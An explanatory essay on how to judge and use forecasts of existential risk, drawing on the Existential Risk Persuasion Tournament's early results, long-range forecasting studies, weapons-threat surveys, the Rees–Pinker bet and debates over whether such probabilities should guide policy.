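Anyone who checks the extinction forecasts in 2100 will find that the lower one scored better, even if the risk was 50%, because people can only collect evidence in worlds where people survive. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The exception is anyone among the fewer than 5,000 survivors that the tournament's definition of extinction allows.

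Suppose 100 planets like Earth each had a 1% chance of extinction per century, and another 100 each had a 50% chance. After a century, about 99 of the safer planets and 50 of the more dangerous ones would still have people. Historians on all 149 would find an unbroken record of survival, even on the planets where the chance of extinction had been 50%.

Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. Some treat survival as ordinary evidence. Of the 149 surviving planets, 99 are safe, so a historian who was initially 50% sure of living on a safe planet should now be 66% sure. Others think the historians should stay at 50%, because they could never have observed their own extinction and so their survival is not evidence that their planet is safe.

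A common objection to the second view involves a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty good marksmen. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but still has an excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. This is a persuasive case for treating survival as evidence, but survival is still a weak test of the XPT forecasts, because even on the first view a century of it only moves a reader from 50% to 48.7%.

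Selection could also distort the record of the distant past. A disaster big enough to stop humans from evolving can't appear in Earth's past, however common such disasters are on other planets.

Human extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts, but this problem mostly disappears for smaller disasters. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, the survivors could record it, so forecasts of global catastrophe can be shown to be too low as well as too high.

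### Warnings can change the outcome

A forecast can also help to prevent what it predicts. Suppose experts correctly put the chance of a biological attack in the next decade at 20%. The forecast alarms governments, which secure their laboratories and cut the risk to 5%. No attack occurs, and the experts wrongly appear to have exaggerated the danger.

Forecasters who exaggerated a danger can also claim that the response to their warning averted it. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress warned that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). That condition doesn't specify which actions would have been decisive enough, so if no attack came, supporters could credit the response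 and critics could say the danger was never that large.

Forecasters can reduce this ambiguity by giving two probabilities in advance, one if governments adopt a particular measure and one if they don't. Only one of the two can be scored, because governments will either adopt the measure or not, but nobody can choose the condition afterwards.

### The tournament's first results

Since the long-run forecasts can't be scored in time, researchers check the same people's forecasts about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

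Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
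| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1, which separates the two groups far more than a century of survival would. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the same improvements in language models lie behind all four, so the real figure is much lower.

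The Mathematical Olympiad result tested the two groups' views on the speed of AI progress. The groups disagree mostly about how dangerous very capable AI would be, and a gold medal is poor evidence about that. A superforecaster who accepts having been wrong about the Olympiad could reasonably expect AGI decades sooner and still think that humans would keep control of it.

Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment, in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that progress on tests such as MATH was so fast that the results fell at the far end of what both groups had thought possible. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind made the largest errors, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those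 of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

The XPT's forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

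The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may therefore not reflect a deeper understanding of AI, though different experts may have made the two sets of forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

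Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

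A forecasting rule that always predicts no change can score well and still be useless for existential risk. It would predict each year that humanity will survive, and it would be right until the year humanity died out. A good score in years without a catastrophe therefore can't show that a forecaster would recognise one coming.

Accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the institute had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasts of the most accurate quarter therefore can't settle whether the risk is nearer to the experts' figure or the superforecasters'. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, the study could have missed a modest relationship. But its results don't justify dismissing the experts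 because superforecasters are better at forecasting, or the superforecasters because they were wrong about AI.

### What 2030 will add

The next large batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The question is odd because it depends on one man's judgement and on his stating it publicly, but the gap between the two forecasts makes it one of the more revealing ones.

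Other questions on AI concern its economic effects. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the share of US output from software and information services. For climate change, forecasters predicted the global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. Further questions cover nuclear weapons that cause significant casualties and international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

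Some of these forecasts can't show which group is more accurate. Both groups predicted about two such health emergencies by 2030, so any result will count equally for or against them. The temperature in 2030 will also be weak evidence on the disagreement described earlier, over how much harm a given amount of warming would do.

The 2030 results should be more useful for judging forecasting skill. Forecasts made in 2022 will then be eight years old, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from everyone else. A clear pattern would be better evidence than anything available now, but relying on it would still mean assuming that people who forecast well over eight years also forecast well over 78.

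### Accuracy over decades

Good evidence on forecasts of ten years or more is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments on the subject rely on anecdotes, with optimists listing old predictions that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed. A proper experiment takes at least ten years, and old forecasts are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy notes that even when a forecast is precise, the statistics needed to check it may no longer be reliable or public.

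In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the idea of superforecasters, asked specialists and generalists to predict events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change.

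Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. So expertise can improve forecasts over decades on some subjects, but nobody yet knows whether AI takeover is one of them.

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and for partly understood reasons, and the researchers acknowledge it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. They also excluded events that happen in less than 5% of cases over 25 years. This rules out almost every forecast of extinction, so the study offers no direct evidence about such forecasts.

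The researchers list other weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and forecasters had little time to think. People counted as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw that subject as central to their work.

Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single event that nearly everyone considered unlikely could therefore have changed the conclusion about who forecast well. Any ranking of forecasters based on an uneventful period may be unreliable for the same reason, which is especially relevant to forecasts of rare disasters.

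The study also notes that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates over long periods, because they form an impression of how dangerous a situation is and then give much the same number for any period. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

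A forecaster who greatly overestimates the risk over the next five years, but barely raises the figure for the next 25, may get a good score by accident because the two errors can cancel out. Tetlock's participants also gave forecasts of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, and the last of these forecasts run until 2097.

### Biological attacks that didn't come

The dates of a few forecasts closer to existential risk have already passed. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. He published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), hoping the survey would help to strengthen efforts against the spread of weapons. He stressed that it was not a scientific poll.

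| Attack somewhere in the world | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorism | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The median forecasts for chemical attacks show the mistake with horizons. They were 15% for both five and ten years, which implies no risk in the second five years. If the risk had stayed constant, the ten-year figure would have been about 28%.

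*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks happened in the first ten years or in the years that followed. That doesn't prove the experts wrong, because the median expert had given a dirty bomb a 25% chance and so thought it three times as likely that there wouldn't be one. In December 2009, a commentator on Arms Control Wonk (2009) had read the forecasts differently, suggesting that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

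Forecasts of biological attacks are also hard to test. A median forecast of 20% over ten years implies an 80% chance of no attack, while a forecast of 2% implies a 98% chance. The likelihood ratio between them is 0.82, so the decade without an attack favors the lower forecast, but only weakly.

Combining the four kinds of attack gives a stronger test. Lugar suggested that the answers implied a combined risk of as much as 70% over ten years, which leaves as little as a 30% chance of no attack, the actual outcome. A forecaster who put the combined risk at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance, three times as much. This is moderate evidence that the group as a whole was too worried, and much stronger evidence against the individuals who gave very high figures, such as the roughly 14% who put the risk of a biological attack at 50% to 59%. Some of them may have written 50% to mean that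 they had no idea.

Booker and colleagues go further and call the experts' predictive ability poor, though they say that judging the experts was not their aim. As part of their case, they extend the five-year question to four successive periods, up to 2025. If the chance were 25% in each period, the chance of four quiet periods in a row would be only 32%. But the experts had forecast only the first period, and they might well have expected the danger to fall once governments acted, since prompting that action was the purpose of the exercise.

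In another calculation, Booker and colleagues took the survey answers as a starting point and updated them to account for the absence of attacks. The average estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years fell from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they don't trust the survey enough to build on it. Still, it shows that one decade without an attack should lower such a forecast only modestly.

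Of 119 documents that cite the survey, Booker and colleagues found only 14 that criticised its methods or results. Most of the others repeated the figures without caveats. As a result, a survey that a senator meant to start a discussion became a standard source for the probability of an attack.

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues used the Delphi method to ask experts how likely a biological attack was within ten years. That decade ended in 2025 with no known large-scale biological attack. An expert who had said 60% gave this outcome a 40% chance, and one who had said 5% gave it 95%, a ratio of about 2.4 in favour of the lower forecast. This is some evidence for the lower forecast, but not much, because outcomes with a 40% chance happen often.

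The two surveys together cover about twenty years. If an expert had given a 20% chance of an attack in each decade, and the decades were independent, the chance of no attack in either would have been 64%. So the record is evidence against forecasts that an attack was more likely than not, but it barely tests forecasts that gave an attack a smaller but still serious chance. It is an even weaker test of forecasts of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, which is much rarer than the attacks these experts had in mind.

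### The bet on a million casualties

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that biological terrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet him $400 that it wouldn't. Covid-19 reached that scale, with about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the bet also depended on the cause, and scientists could not agree whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed naturally from animals to people.

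In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) admits that the terms of the bet were too vague to settle it. Neither man had imagined an event whose origin would be so unclear. Tetlock and colleagues consider a question precise enough if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means, a test that would have exposed the problem. Even terms that passed this test might not have settled the bet, because the two men, unlike a clairvoyant, had no way of finding out where the virus came from.

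In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a substitute test for their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus escaped from a laboratory, complained that this made the result depend on bureaucrats who did not want to give an opinion. One of the 11 agencies no longer existed. The matching Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as no, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

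By then, however, both men leaned towards a laboratory origin. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6, while stressing that he was uncertain and that winning the bet wouldn't resolve the question. The bet's official result is therefore almost worthless as evidence about the risk of biological accidents.

A clear answer would have been stronger evidence if it had favoured Rees. Someone who had put the chance of such an event at 50% in 2017 would then have given the actual outcome ten times the probability given by someone who had said 5%. A clear natural origin would have favoured the 5% forecast by less than two to one. The even stakes of $400 are also very little evidence of what the two men believed. At even stakes, Rees's side suits anyone who puts the chance above 50% and Pinker's suits anyone who puts it below, so Pinker would have had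 reason to take the bet whether he thought the risk was 1% or 40%.

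## Whether the numbers should guide decisions

Governments and funders have to decide how much to spend on these dangers long before anyone can check the forecasts. Some critics want them to set the probabilities aside, at least for AI. Forecasters reply that every decision about a risk relies on some probability, so people may as well state it.

### The case against using them

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, by calculating it from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a good forecasting record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that none of these works for extinction from AI. Car insurers have data on many similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI risk have looked to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution,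 but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

A good track record doesn't help much either, even apart from the long wait for results, because a forecaster could have an excellent one while putting every one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better on a common scoring rule. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

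Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because trained generalists have done better in past research. The tournament's early results don't support that preference. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that the experts did better on AI.

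They are mainly concerned about governments using the forecasts, and don't object to companies doing so. A state that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and they don't think a guess is a good enough explanation for, say, a ban on releasing AI models openly. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be so confident about that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Both questions are fair, because unreliable estimates could be too low as well as too high.

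The philosopher David Thorstad also thinks that many estimates of existential risk are inflated and rest on too little evidence. One theme of the podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk* is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By that standard, one person's judgement is weak evidence for a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century.

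*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that high estimates can also weaken the case for reducing the risk. Its model extends earlier work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In a simple version, the risk is the same in every century. If humanity survives this century, it lasts about four more on average when the risk is 20%, and 99 more when it is 1%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds an average of 0.04 future centuries at 20% and about one at 1%. The gain is smaller at 20% because a humanity that avoids one disaster will probably meet another soon. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring this later risk among the errors in estimates of the value of risk reduction.

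The argument depends on the danger lasting. Suppose that after this century there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% per century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected length of the future is then about 100 centuries, nearly all of it from the case where the risk drops. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a related point by quoting Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. Thorstad's calculation matters mostly to people who want to reduce the risk for the sake of distant generations. Thorstad agrees that even a 1% chance of extinction this century would be frightening.

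Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to who produces the numbers. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work. Many also share unusual views about the future, which affect what they count as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity should spread through space might count a permanent halt to technological progress as one, even if everyone lived well. A forecast of "existential catastrophe" therefore contains a moral judgement that readers can't see in the percentage, and Cremer and Kemp worry that the percentage makes that judgement look scientific.

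Cremer and Kemp also fear how governments might respond to an alarming number. Leaders have often used emergencies to gain powers and then kept them. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. They want citizens' assemblies to debate any drastic policy before governments adopt it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly objected in 2000 that, for physics experiments, the scientists a laboratory chose to consult were in effect deciding how much risk the rest of the world should accept.

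The public has a strong claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is less clear that a wider group would estimate the risk better. Cremer and Kemp cite research in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than groups whose members were individually better at solving them. However, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question.

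### The case for stating them

Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris that officials already rely on unstated forecasts. People who debate AI risk at a congressional hearing assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but they rarely say how big they think it is. The experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. Given these estimates, people at the hearing could say which they found more plausible and what the other group had missed. Both groups could be wrong, but the disagreement would be explicit. Karger compares this with inflation, which economists have asked professional forecasters about since the 1960s. A similar series for existential risk would show how opinions change and which policies people expect to work.

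*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. The argument is weaker for extinction forecasts, which nobody can score in time to help. Weather forecasts have saved lives, but Karger admits that there is less evidence that people's subjective forecasts are useful. Policymakers also can't easily act on a number from strangers who don't explain it.

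Ord argues for using numbers because readers can take the same words to mean very different risks. He asked readers to treat his figures as a guide to "the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. In another passage, quoted in *Critical review of The Precipice*, he warned against exaggeration because it makes careful analysis harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that numbers don't remove the vagueness, because experts turn vague fears into percentages that policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan's "optimistic" estimate of 15% supports their point.

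Very low numbers can mislead too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is correct. The full calculation is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

An argument may imply that a risk is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Weak evidence is therefore a reason to distrust tiny estimates as well as large ones.

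### One safety measure at three probabilities

Imagine that a government can pay for a safety measure that removes 1% of the risk that AI kills everyone by 2100, so that a 3% risk would fall to 2.97%. The government values each of the 8.3 billion people alive at $1 million and ignores future generations. Preventing a certain extinction would then be worth $8,300 trillion, and the measure is worth:

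value = risk × 1% × $8,300 trillion

That comes to about $315 billion using the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, $2.5 trillion using the AI experts' 3%, and $21 trillion using the safety leaders' 25%. The safety leaders' figure also covers permanent disempowerment, but the example treats all three as forecasts of extinction. The break-even risk in the table is the risk at which the measure's value equals its cost.

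| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.12% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $1 trillion | 1.2% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $10 trillion | 12% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $50 trillion | 60% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

At $100 billion or $50 trillion, the government doesn't need to choose between the estimates. At $1 trillion, it has to decide whether the risk is above 1.2%, but not whether it is 3% or 25%. A doctoral researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, because a figure for AI doom matters only for particular decisions.

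The example supports Karger's claim about hidden forecasts. A government that turns down the measure at $1 trillion is acting as if the risk were below 1.2%, unless it rejects some other part of the calculation. But the calculation doesn't show which estimate is right, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. If all three are inflated and the true risk is 0.001%, the measure is worth only $830 million, and $100 billion would be far too much to pay for it, even though all three estimates would justify that price.

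Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the $100 billion measure would be justified only if its other benefits, such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks, were worth about $100 billion. The rule protects against inflated forecasts, but following it would also mean rejecting a measure worth three times its cost on the superforecasters' estimate.

The other assumptions can matter more than the probability. The highest of the three probability estimates is 66 times the lowest, but the share of the risk that a safety law removes might be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold range. The result also depends on whose lives the government counts. If it counted only about 4% of humanity, roughly the US share, the measure would be worth $13 billion at a probability of 0.38% and about $100 billion at 3%. If the measure cost $100 billion, it would then be clearly worthwhile only at the highest estimate, 25%.

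A forecast also depends on what forecasters expect people to do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone were sure that a mission would deflect it, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. The superforecasters may have given 0.38% partly because they expected governments to act, so their figure can't show that action is unnecessary. To decide whether to adopt a measure, a government needs the paired forecasts described earlier, one with the measure and one without.

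Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. The benefits clearly outweighed the harm when Clancy left out pandemics that could end civilisation. When Clancy included them, the answer depended on whether the forecasts came from the experts or the superforecasters, and on how much the distant future matters.

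### Agreement on where to spend more

People who disagree about a risk may still agree on what to do next. In the XPT, both groups gave AI the largest share of extra money and researchers. The one exception was the superforecasters' final division of $50 billion from scratch, in which nuclear war got the largest share.

The superforecasters wanted extra money to go to AI even though they thought nuclear war almost twice as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. These views are consistent if earlier spending has already paid for the best work on nuclear war. If another $10,000 would remove five times as large a share of the AI risk as of the nuclear risk, AI is the better choice even if its risk is half as likely. So a high probability alone doesn't justify spending. Hadshar notes that if nothing could reduce the risk from AI, its size wouldn't matter when deciding where to spend.

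This agreement is limited because participants had to divide a fixed sum among the dangers, so even someone who thought all the dangers were tiny would have put one first. Their answers don't show how much either group would take from schools or hospitals, or whether they would support a costly limit on AI development. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar odds of severe harm over 1,000 years, which Rodriguez took as a reason for both to want many of the same precautions. But the sceptics had less reason to hurry, and a government deciding whether to delay a new system this year needs to know how urgent the danger is.

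### How governments manage without a single number

RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government doesn't rank its six dangers by their probability over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues explain that there is too little evidence on several of them, and they doubt that even careful surveys of experts would help much with a danger as new as AI. They also think comparing such different dangers by probability would hide more than it revealed.

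They still give probabilities where there is a physical record. The largest kind of volcanic eruption has about a 0.0067% chance each year, or 0.2% over 30 years. For nuclear war this century, they report estimates from negligible to more than 80%. They give no figure for an AI catastrophe and call its likelihood deeply uncertain. They also warn readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability.

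They describe how each danger could unfold and where someone could interrupt it, instead of ranking the dangers. They consider four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health. Their example is a solar storm that threatens the power grid. A government could shield the equipment, switch it off when a warning comes, keep spare transformers, or store food for a long blackout. It can identify these options without knowing the chance of a storm, though it would need at least a rough idea of that chance to decide how many transformers to buy.

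Willis and colleagues advise governments to make detailed plans where the evidence is good enough, pay for research where it is poor, and keep plans flexible where research can't settle the question. They found little evidence on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, so they lean towards research for those two. This avoids false precision, but it could leave a government unprepared if the danger arrives before the evidence does. Their list of possible measures for AI also includes pausing development until safety protocols exist, the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

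Many governments also publish a national risk register, a list of emergencies to prepare for. The UK's National Risk Register 2025, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites, sorts risks into broad bands for likelihood and impact and looks only a few years ahead. This works well for floods and power cuts, but it would make extinction from AI look negligible on almost anyone's forecast, since even the XPT's AI experts put it at 0.02% by 2030. If the danger rises later, each new edition could still rate it as negligible until little time was left to prepare. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued in 2023 that national assessments should include global catastrophes, which would probably require longer horizons. But the compilers of a register that ran to 2100 would have to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, or use a band wide enough to hold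 both.
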